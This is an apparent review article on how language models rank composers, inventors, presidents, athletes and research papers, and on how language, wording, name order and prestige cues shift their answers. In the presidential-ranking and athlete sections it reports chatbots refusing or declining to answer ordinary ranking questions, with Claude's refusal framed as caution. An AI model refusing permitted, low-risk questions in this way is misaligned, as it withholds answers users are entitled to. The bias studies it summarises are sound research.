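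| Chemist | Marie Curie, 67.9% | Dmitri Mendeleev, 65.6% |

In all 15 professions, one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers. Goethals and Rhue call this the superstar effect. Newton was the most common mathematician in all ten languages, and Shakespeare the most common writer. The most common political figure varied more by language. It was Gandhi in six languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

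These numbers count mentions, not first places. The average answer named 5.8 people, and Bach appeared in 77.9% of the answers about composers, so the models often named both him and Mozart. A mention also isn't always praise. Hitler appeared in 30.3% of the answers about political figures, which is less surprising given that two of the adjectives were "most famous" and "most influential". The counts are rough because the program that extracted names split Tim Berners-Lee into two computer scientists, "Tim Berners" and "Lee".

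Prompts with "greatest" produced 1,098 different names, and those with "most famous" produced 886. In an earlier version of the study, Goethals and Rhue (2024) called the differences between adjectives slight. But their lists of the most common names pool all five adjectives, so they can't show whether, for example, Mozart leads for "greatest" and Bach for "most influential". A difference like that would reflect the change in criterion rather than instability in the rankings.

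The three models are now more than two years old, and no one seems to have repeated these questions about greatness more recently. Later studies have tested how language affects models' answers to related questions.

### The language of the question

Translating a question is meant to leave the decision unchanged, like a paraphrase. In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others named two claimants. The researchers assigned each claimant the main language of the country that claims the achievement, then compared how often the 75,896 answers named that person in that language and in the others:

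| Claimant | Invention | Language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

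Language mattered most for claimants who are well known mainly in one country. On average, asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. For open questions alone, the multiplier was 3.01, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. The models presented a single inventor as settled fact in 11.2% of answers to open questions, but in 3.1% of answers when the question named two claimants. Naming both candidates therefore makes the model less likely to leave one out, but these results don't show which of the two it favours.

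As a control, Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging, whose rival inventors were all assigned English as their language. The language of the question made little or no difference in that case. Bach and Mozart would both count as German-language candidates, so translating the question should matter less when comparing Bach with Mozart than when comparing Bach with Tchaikovsky.

The effect may arise because Russian text mentions Popov more often than English text does. It barely shrank when the researchers controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because article length is only a crude measure of how much has been written about someone.

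Language also affects how favourably models write about political figures. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 people in the official United Nations languages that each model supported. The prompts took the form "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated its writer's attitude to the person from "very negative" to "very positive". This method avoids asking for an opinion directly, but the result depends on how the model reads descriptions as well as how it writes them.

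The researchers labelled people by their political positions and compared the average attitudes to each group. They first subtracted each language's overall average so that generally warmer descriptions in one language would not distort the comparison. Models prompted in Chinese were relatively favourable to people who supported China, and models prompted in Russian to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. Prompts in English, French and Spanish gave similar results to one another, with relatively favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism.

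A model's country of origin made a similar difference. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people with progressive social views, and Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, because companies disclose little about how they choose training text and adjust their models afterwards.

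Those models date from 2024, but a newer test had a similar result. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39 survey questions about the leaders of 197 countries. The models generally favoured democratic leaders, but were more favourable to authoritarian ones in Mandarin than in English.

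*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that models' answers agreed almost completely across languages on statements about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. On a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, however, the Russian answers' agreement with the overall consensus was only 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement.

Someone who compares a model's answers to one question in English and one in Russian may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages for and against a position and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

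Model, language and topic together explained 12% of the variation in the neutral passages. Language accounted for 62% of the explained variation and the choice of model for 12%. The remaining 88% of the total variation was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, each written from a different prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't change this, so the variation came from the prompts rather than from randomness between runs. But the prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of the topic, so 88% overestimates the effect of rewording alone.

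The effect of language varies, so a tester can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a language's effect depended mostly on the topic. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the shifts between English, Spanish and French changed when researchers told a model to adopt an Argentine political identity.

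### Forty presidential actions over thirty days

People who use a chatbot can't set its temperature or see exactly which model is answering. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how stable chatbots' judgments are under these conditions. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, he tested five configurations through their ordinary chat interfaces: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

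Each chatbot rated 40 actions by the Obama, Biden and two Trump administrations. The prompt asked for each action's net effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population over 50 years, from −5 to +5, with a confidence rating and a short reason. Another prompt asked the chatbots to rate the size of the benefit from 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Vasilyev ran each prompt twice in a row every day, always in a new chat. Both runs listed the items in the same order, which changed daily. This produced 12,000 ratings of actions and 4,500 of reforms.

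He measured instability by the average gap between two ratings of the same action, ignoring which was higher:

| Ratings compared | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.39 for Claude and Gemini, 0.55 for Mistral |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 for Claude and Gemini, about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
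| The two Opus settings, same day | 0.38 |

The gap for the same chatbot on the same day is repeat noise. The gap was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger the next day, when the list was in a new order. The design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from that of a day passing, but order is the likelier cause because the gap for Claude and Gemini grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following 24 days, or a few thousandths of a point per day. How far an action moved in the list made little difference, so the cause was probably not a preference for early or late places. An action's rating may instead depend on which other actions come before it, though Vasilyev didn't test this.

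Two different configurations rated the same action on the same day with opposite signs in 4.3% of comparisons, and more than one point apart in 12%. When the same chatbot answered twice, its ratings had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude configurations, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. A few actions were more divisive than these averages suggest. Expanded parole and asylum admissions got a positive rating 54% of the time, a negative one 29% and a zero 17%. Ratings of the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5.

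The 4.3% does not measure flips in the way the swap test does. If two actions have average ratings of 2.6 and 2.4, ordinary noise can reverse their order without changing either sign, so a ranking of all 40 actions could be less stable than the signs.

The chatbots also gave similar reasons. Vasilyev took one chatbot's comments on an action and ranked all of a second chatbot's comments by how similar they were to those. The second chatbot's comments on the same action ranked near the top. The rankings scored 0.80 to 0.84, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because comments on the same action share a subject.

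The average ratings of each administration's actions were +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. All five configurations produced this order. Their confidence was generally lower for the later administrations, whose long-term effects are harder to know.

This agreement doesn't show that the order is right, particularly since three of the five configurations come from one company. Vasilyev notes that most studies of models' political views find left-of-centre leanings, which could produce this order whatever the actions' real effects. The order could also reflect those effects, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

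The averages also depend on which actions are on the list. Vasilyev chose them with the help of Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the judges, and each administration has only 9 to 12. A different selection might reverse the order of Obama and Biden, who are 0.61 points apart. Asking about the same 40 actions for a month can't show how likely that is.

Vasilyev used one English wording for the actions throughout, so his results don't show whether the ratings would stay stable if the actions were reworded. Rewording made ratings less consistent in the 880-item benchmark and could do the same here, although many of the changes might cancel out in an administration's average. He also didn't test whether naming the administration behind an action changes its rating.

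### Changes to the service

During the month, changes in the chat services shifted the ratings three times. The largest shift came on September 27, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The main visible sign was that "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat". The average absolute value of Mistral's ratings of actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its ratings moved closer to those of the other chatbots. This change accounts for most of Mistral's large gap after 25 days.

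On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings. Zeros made up 8% of ratings at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. The ratings returned to normal on the day of the release. Nothing in the interface had changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

He noticed the change in Claude Sonnet 5 only because he asked it every day for its training cutoff date. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial, but its ratings of the presidential actions changed little.

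Changes like these can ruin a test of wording. If a tester asks one version of a question in the first half of a month and a paraphrase in the second half, a change in the service will look like an effect of the paraphrase. Alternating the two versions on the same day largely avoids the problem.

### A disputed ranking of presidents

In June 2025, a division of the Media Research Center, a conservative US group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The division, MRC Free Speech America (2025), reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer. The group saw the low rankings as political bias.

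Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, then sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta demanding an explanation. In a press release, his office called the prompt a "straightforward historical question" and said the low rankings ignored Trump's pro-Israel record.

The chatbots' reasons suggest they applied different criteria. Grok and DeepSeek cited the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. Gemini and ChatGPT cited his response to the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, and Meta AI cited his threats against Harvard over antisemitism, which it described as overreach. The prompt didn't specify whether to judge presidents by their statements, their policy towards Israel or their treatment of universities.

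The group reported one answer from each chatbot, so we can't tell whether the answers differ because the chatbots differ or because each chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Some of the chatbots could also search the web, while DeepSeek, as the group used it, could not.

In *How NOT to test AI models*, the technology writer David Strom described a larger test by the developer Bob Matsuoka, who ran hundreds of prompts in four styles. Matsuoka gave the presidents' surnames alone or with their parties and years in office, and repeated each version. Every model ranked Trump last or next to last except Grok 3, which ranked him first.

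Matsuoka also tried Claude 4 Sonnet, which the original test left out. Given only the question, the model refused to answer, citing the "complex factors and subjective interpretations" involved in a ranking. When he added historical records, policy frameworks and criteria, it gave a detailed ranking. Strom and Matsuoka interpret the refusal as caution rather than bias against Trump.

Besides making the model willing to answer, the added criteria and records may have influenced its ranking. Criteria determine what the presidents are ranked on, and the choice of records can favour one president over another. To find out which addition mattered, a tester would have to supply the criteria and the records separately, and try records chosen by people with opposing views.

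Studies can easily leave refusals out of their results. Vasilyev started a new chat whenever a chatbot refused to give ratings, so his data contain no refusals. If a model refuses under one wording but gives a ranking under another, the wording has changed the outcome, but a flip rate that counts only changes of winner will miss it.

### Uses in research

Historians seem to have made little use of model rankings. The closest examples come from political science and concern something narrower than greatness.

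*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (2023) used pairwise comparisons to place US senators on political scales. One scale measured support for abortion rights, for which political scientists had too little data to build a scale by the usual methods. This scale placed Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, two Republicans who describe themselves as pro-choice, among the Democrats. The result is a useful check because their position was already known.

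*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used four models to score the power of the state and of society in different countries over time. The researchers repeated the scoring for France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon with prompts translated into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic. They concluded that the scores depended more on the historical record the models had learned than on the language of the prompt. However, the models often reasoned in English even when prompted in another language, so the researchers warned that the test may understate the effect of language.

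## Athletes and teams

Few controlled tests have examined how wording affects language models' answers about the greatest athlete of all time. A hobby experiment in May 2026 produced a detailed ranking of basketball players but used only one prompt. The more careful studies use questions about Olympic medals and football results, which have correct answers.

### Ranking 144 basketball players

The hobbyist had five small open models compare 144 past and present NBA basketball players. Each model judged all 10,296 possible pairs once and had to name a winner for each. Of the 51,480 replies, 51,473 were usable.

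The hobbyist asked each model "Who is the better NBA player" and told it to consider "career achievements, impact, skill, and legacy". The hobbyist then turned the answers into Elo ratings of the players, with one set for each model and one for all five models combined. Every player started at 1500, and the average stays at 1500 because the winner of each comparison gains as many points as the loser loses.

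Michael Jordan came first in the combined ranking, ahead of Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and LeBron James. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 agreed most often, picking the same winner in 80% of pairs, while Gemma 3 and Mistral agreed least often, at 63%. Two models choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The models agreed much better about the most celebrated players. All five put Jordan in their top three, although Llama 3.1 ranked Nikola Jokić first and Mistral chose Bill Russell. They disagreed most about Lamar Odom, a forward who won two championships with the Los Angeles Lakers. The last column shows what each rating implies about his chance of winning a comparison with an average player on the list:

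| Model | Odom's rating | Implied chance of beating an average candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 729 | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 911 | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 947 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1347 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 1836 | 87% |

Some of the disagreement relates to the players' eras. Gemma 3 gave its highest average ratings to players who started in the 1950s and 1960s, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 tended to rate recent players higher. The prompt listed four criteria without saying how to weigh them, so one model may have given more weight to legacy and another to skill. The models may also have little information about players like Odom. All five models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and more capable models can agree more closely, as the chatbots in Vasilyev's test did on the order of four presidential administrations.

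### One order, one sentence

The hobbyist asked about each pair in only one order, and acknowledged that this might matter. Without the swap test, nobody can tell how many verdicts depended on which player came first. The share could be large for small models. In *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs from one set of essays when the order was reversed. Jordan and Odom are probably easier to rank than two student essays, but many of the 10,296 pairs are much more closely matched than Jordan and Odom.

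The effect of a preference for the first name depends on how the program ordered the names. If it shuffled them, each player came first in about half of his 143 comparisons, and the preference would mostly add noise to the ranking. If it worked down a fixed list, the player at the top came first every time and the player at the bottom never did, so the preference would push the ranking towards the order of the list.

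A shared position bias could also make the models seem to agree about basketball. Two judges who know nothing about the sport, see the names in the same order and each pick the first one 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, which isn't far below the 63% for Gemma 3 and Mistral.

A large number of votes doesn't remove a bias that comes from the prompt. Averaging over 143 comparisons reduces the random variation in a player's rating, but all 51,473 answers were replies to the same instructions. If the word "legacy" gives retired players an advantage, it does so in every comparison, and another 50,000 votes would only make the estimate of that advantage more precise. To test the wording separately from the four criteria, the hobbyist would have to keep the criteria and rephrase the rest of the prompt.

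Elo ratings also depend on the order in which the program processes the results. With the hobbyist's settings, losing to a player rated 400 points lower reduces a player's rating by about 29 points. Two such losses near the end would lower Jordan's rating by more than his 47-point lead over Abdul-Jabbar, while the same losses near the beginning would affect his final rating much less. Since every player met every other, counting wins would have avoided this problem.

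### Men's events by default

The basketball prompt made clear which athletes it covered. Many questions about sport don't, and the model then has to guess.

In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked six models who had won the medals in Olympic team events held for both men and women between 1988 and 2021, with 169 events for each gender. Some questions specified the men's or women's event, while others left that out, such as one about the 2012 "Rowing Coxed Eights event". Three student annotators marked which countries each answer named.

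Biester scored each answer by how well its countries matched the real medallists, ignoring the order of the medals:

accuracy = 2 × (medal-winning countries named) / (countries named + countries that won medals)

She then calculated three measures of bias, each running from −1 (favouring women) to 1 (favouring men):

- **Knowledge:** average accuracy on men's events minus average accuracy on women's events, when the question specifies which.
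- **Explicit bias:** for vague questions where the answer says whose results it gives, the share of answers with only men's medallists minus the share with only women's.
- **Implicit bias:** for vague questions where the answer doesn't say, how well it matches the men's results minus how well it matches the women's.

The 2012 eights show how the last measure works. Germany, Canada and Great Britain won the men's medals, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands won the women's. A model that answers "Germany, Canada and Great Britain" scores 1 against the men's results and 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 against the women's, so the implicit bias is 0.67.

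| Model | Accuracy when the question is specific | Knowledge | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The models showed no statistically significant differences in knowledge between women's and men's results. When the question was vague, however, they tended to give the men's results. The explicit bias was significant for every model except the two Llamas, and the implicit bias was significant for most models.

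Implicit bias is harder for a user to notice because nothing in the answer shows that it covers only the men's event. It was uncommon in GPT-4o, which stated the gender in 86% of its answers to vague questions, but the larger Llama left the gender out in 53%.

The implicit scores probably understate the tendency. When the same three countries win both events, the score is 0 whichever event the model answered for. If a model often gets the medallists wrong, its answers will also match neither event well, which may be why the two least accurate models have the lowest implicit scores.

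The direction of the bias depended on the sport. Averaged over the models, answers to vague questions favoured men most in fencing (0.43) and swimming (0.36) and barely at all in basketball (0.05), but favoured women in artistic gymnastics (−0.32). Biester suggests the models reflect how the media cover each sport. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in Persian and English, with almost no women in football, basketball, wrestling or boxing and more in gymnastics and figure skating.

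The six models date from 2024, and they were tested on recalling medals rather than judging greatness. But a request for "the greatest footballer" likewise doesn't specify whether women are included. If a model ranks only men, adding "male or female" could change the list of candidates without changing how the model rates any of them.

### Greatest athlete or greatest basketball player?

The group being compared can affect which athletes a chatbot names. *We asked ChatGPT who the greatest athlete of all time is* (Gaines, June 2023), an early press test, reported that the chatbot named six candidates: Michael Jordan, Serena Williams, Usain Bolt, Pelé, Lionel Messi and Michael Phelps. When asked for the greatest NBA player, it named seven, including Jordan and LeBron James, who was not on the first list.

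Gaines took James's absence from the first list as evidence against the argument that he was greater than Jordan. The two answers are consistent with a small gap between the players, though. The first list covers five sports and has two names only for football, so a chatbot selecting athletes from a range of sports would have left James out even if it ranked him just behind Jordan. Gaines reported one answer to each question, so random variation between repeated answers could also explain the omission.

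In a more recent test, according to Everything-PR's *What Does AI Say About the Greatest Olympian?* (2026), five chatbots and search tools all named Phelps as the greatest Olympian. With "athlete" in place of "Olympian", Gemini and Google's AI Overviews switched to Bolt, and Claude did not commit to an answer. The change is plausible, since Phelps has 23 Olympic gold medals to Bolt's eight, while "athlete" may put more weight on Bolt's world records.

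Everything-PR is a public relations trade site that draws marketing advice from these results, and its article summarizes the answers instead of quoting them. Its sample prompts also differ by more than one word. The Olympian prompt is an open question, but the athlete prompt is "Is Usain Bolt or Michael Phelps the greater athlete?" This limits the choice to two people and names Bolt first, so position bias could have produced the same switch.

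Everything-PR's companion test on tennis, *What Does AI Say About the Tennis GOAT Debate?* (2026), suggests that narrower questions produce more agreement. Three of the five systems named Novak Djokovic as the greatest men's player and two wouldn't choose, but all five named Rafael Nadal as the greatest on clay, where he won 14 French Open titles. Narrowing the question to clay changes the criterion and also selects the part of the comparison where one player's record is clearest.

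### Forecasts, which results can settle

Forecasts can be checked against results, so a tester can tell whether changing the prompt made the answers better or worse. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, predict all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. They varied the prompt, access to web search and how long before the match the model made its forecast, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

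With one prompt, the model had to choose the most likely score first and then give the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. With the other, it had to estimate the probabilities first and derive the score from them. This tests the order in which the model works out its answer, so it provides little evidence about ordinary paraphrases. The researchers also kept the order of the two teams fixed, so the results can't show whether swapping them would change the predictions.

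They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and what happened (1 for the actual result, 0 for the others). If a model gives the first team a 50% chance of winning, a draw 30% and the second team 20%, and the first team wins, the score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.67.

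The average Brier scores under the two prompts differed by only 0.0008, which could easily be chance. Web search improved the average much more, from 0.535 to 0.512 for forecasts made a day ahead.

The prompt did change what the models predicted, though a test of accuracy alone would have missed this. When they started with the probabilities, they chose a drawn score about 4 percentage points more often, although the average probability they gave to a draw fell slightly. Their predicted score also matched their most probable result less often, in 62.4% of forecasts compared with 69.0% without web search. A mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction, because 1–1 can be the most likely score even when the first team is more likely to win than draw, since the probability of a win is spread across several scores.

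The models also made some of the same wrong predictions. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked for the winner of each group under 28 combinations of model, prompt and web access. All 28 forecasts had Portugal winning Group K, but Colombia won it. For the championship, 18 had France winning and 5 had Spain, which won. One upset doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since a team with a 70% chance of winning fails three times in ten, but over 104 matches a bad forecaster should do measurably worse than a good one.

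### Players from different eras

If a model ranks Michael Jordan above Bill Russell under one wording and below him under another, a tester can report the change but can't score the two wordings against a result. Russell retired in 1969, and no future game will settle which player was better.

Some comparisons between players have a correct answer. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) had models sort 200 NBA players by height, which they did accurately by estimating each player's height separately. Statistics can't settle greatness this way, because someone has to decide which ones count and how much. In *The Definitive NBA GOAT of Every Decade*, Bailey (2026) argues that it is safer to compare players within a decade because basketball has changed so much. Even within a decade, the winner could depend on how his formula weights awards, team success and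 individual statistics.

As with Bach and Mozart, both sides of such a debate have good arguments. *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025), a study of how people used ChatGPT in forum discussions, includes a case for Messi based on his assists and goals per game and one for Cristiano Ronaldo based on his success at several clubs.

*Who's the GOAT?* (Garcia and Martínez Mori, 2024) ranks one tennis player above another only when the evidence is strong enough, and treats other pairs as "too close to call". It combines rankings from different periods, partly so that the result reflects changes in what people valued. It put Djokovic, Nadal and Roger Federer at the top of the men's game, and Steffi Graf and Serena Williams at the top of the women's. The basketball prompt didn't allow a "too close to call" answer, so even a model that rated two players equally had to name one.

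## Scholars and research papers

Experts score papers and databases record who published what, so a tester can check a model's answers about research against some outside standards. Arguments about Jordan and Russell lack these standards.

Researchers have tested models on three tasks: scoring or comparing papers, recommending papers to read or cite, and naming leading scholars. A model that scores a paper normally receives at least its abstract, while a model that names leading scholars has to recall them from training, so a finding about one task may not hold for another.

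### The same paper from two universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, applied the label swap to peer review. They took ten recent PNAS articles and replaced each article's authors with a single invented one. The 40 invented names signalled different genders and races, and each author worked at one of four real universities. Harvard and Stanford are prestigious, while Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, are little-known public universities in the same two states.

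GPT-4o-mini played both a journal editor and a specialist reviewer. It judged every combination of article, name and university 50 times, which gave 80,000 responses to each of five prompts. Versions with no author added another 500 responses per prompt. Before the test, the model had correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

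| Outcome | Any author named, compared with none | Low-prestige university, compared with high-prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | 1.3% higher | 1.0% lower |
| Reviewer's quality score | 1.0% higher | 0.6% lower |
| Editor rejects without review | 0.03 points less often | 0.02 points more often |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 1.7 points less often | 0.5 points more often |

The reviewer recommended rejection 6.7% of the time overall, so a drop of 1.7 percentage points is about a quarter of the usual rate. Howell and colleagues emphasize this result, but it depends on only 500 anonymous responses. In a group that size, 1.7 points is eight or nine rejections, and some of the difference could be chance. Prestige can't explain the drop, because papers from the two obscure universities still did better than anonymous ones. The penalty for a low-prestige university was smaller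 than the benefit of naming an author.

The prestige penalty is better established, though small, since a 1% loss on a scale of 1 to 100 is at most one point. The penalty appeared in the editor's scores in all three broad fields, from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences, and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect on rejections was only just statistically significant. Gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less on average, but the reviewer treated women less favourably relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

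All ten papers had passed review at a leading journal, so few of them were close to rejection. A one-point penalty could matter more for borderline submissions, as small biases do in other close comparisons.

To find out what a model associates with these authors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 nano invent 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. It gave authors at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with real US figures of 53.7% and 40.8%.

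These associations could explain the prestige penalty, but the evidence connecting them is weak. A different model wrote the CVs, and the large gender gap in those CVs barely appeared in the reviews. A stereotype that appears when a model invents a career may have little influence when the model has a paper to read.

Howell and colleagues also summarize two audits with more papers or more models. In one, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested several models on more than 1,000 economics papers. The models could distinguish strong papers from weak ones, but they rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a prominent male economist or an elite university than when it was anonymous. This sample is much larger but covers only one discipline. A famous economist's name also carries a personal reputation that an invented name lacks.

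The other audit tested nine models on machine-learning papers and found that they consistently favored highly ranked institutions. Some biases were faint in the models' final ratings but clearer in the probabilities they gave to each possible rating.

Human reviewers respond to prestige too. In a randomized trial at an economics journal, hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for papers from top-ranked institutions. Nobody gave the ten PNAS papers to human reviewers under the same conditions, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o-mini is more or less biased than human reviewers.

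### When the criterion is need

Models don't always side with the more privileged academic. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one came from a country in the Global North and the other from one in the Global South. The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South, as a median over the different ranks and resources:

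| Model | Global North person named first | Global South person named first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries. When both countries had the same income, their preference for the Global South was weak or absent. This is compatible with the prestige penalty, because who most needs an article is a different question from whether an article is good.

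The order of the names affected every model, Llama most of all. Claude also declined to choose more often when the person from the Global North came first (5.7% of cases) than when that person came second (1.0%). In a pilot that presented one request at a time, every model approved every request, so the preferences appeared only when the models had to choose.

### Scoring papers against an expert

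Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation, has led much of the work comparing models' scores with experts'. Most of these comparisons use the scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The scale runs from 1\* for nationally recognised work to 4\* for world-leading work, and covers originality, significance and rigour.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tests how the wording of the request affects the scores language models give research articles. The models received the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life science articles, with 58 similar prompts. One researcher had already scored all the articles, so the models' scores were compared with a single person's judgment.

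Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the study, scored every article ten times under each prompt. The researchers averaged the ten scores and measured how well the resulting ranking matched the expert's:

| What the prompt said | Scores that changed on a repeat | Rank correlation with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Use whole stars, based on the title and abstract | 0.6% | 0.167 |
| Use whole stars | 3.1% | 0.348 |
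| Use whole stars or a value between | 29.3% | 0.377 |

The prompt that used whole stars gave the most repeatable scores but the worst ranking. Gemma gave almost every article the same score, with 2,643 of the 2,780 articles getting 3\* in one run. Scores like these rarely change, but they are little help in telling which article is better.

The best wording also depended on the model. Mentioning the title and abstract hurt Gemma's rankings but helped GPT-4.1 mini's. Across the 58 prompts, those that worked well for one of these models tended to work badly for the other. For Llama 4 Scout, the correlation with the expert ranged from 0.027 under the worst prompt to 0.403 under the best. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found that Llama 4 and Mistral sometimes scored the four example articles in the prompt along with the one they were meant to judge.

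### What averaging adds

Averaging repeated scores improves a ranking even when most of the scores are wrong. Suppose an expert gives four articles 4\*, 3\*, 2\* and 1\*, and a model scores each one five times. It usually answers 3\*, but it gives the best article 4\* once, the third 2\* once and the weakest 2\* twice. The averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, which match the expert's order because they include the occasional scores above or below 3\*.

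*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that an average of 30 ChatGPT scores tracks expert judgment better than a single score. It also cites earlier work in which, for most fields, ChatGPT's scores matched the average quality of departments' research more closely than citation rates did.

Averaging over different wordings may help a little more. For four of the models in the 58-prompt study, the average over all the prompts did much better than the best single prompt. Llama 4 Scout's correlation rose to 0.446, and Qwen3 32B's to 0.433 from a best of 0.326. But these models scored each article only once per prompt, so the average used 58 scores per article and the best single prompt used one. Much of the gain may have come from the extra scores.

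The results for Gemma are a fairer test because they compare ten scores from one wording with ten from several. Mixing the wordings raised the correlation slightly, from 0.348 to 0.373, for the basic whole-star prompts. It also protects a user who has no expert scores and can't tell a good wording from a bad one.

None of this shows that the models evaluate research as an expert would. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's scores were best when it received only the title and abstract, not the full text. The study describes these scores as guesses based on the summary. They can still be useful for ranking many papers, since an abstract's claims about the paper's importance are some evidence of quality.

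Correlations are higher for whole departments. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), GPT-4o mini scored universities' research environments, and its scores typically correlated with the REF panels' scores at 0.65 to 0.80. In classics, however, the correlation was not significant. These figures come from a different task and from departmental averages, so they don't mean a model can judge a single article equally well.

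### Comparing papers in pairs

Pairwise comparison avoids giving nearly every article 3\*, because the judge has to pick the better of two papers. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) had several model judges compare pairs of papers and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. Comparing fewer than 2% of the possible pairs was enough to produce a good ranking. For 1,000 papers, that would mean fewer than 10,000 comparisons out of 499,500.

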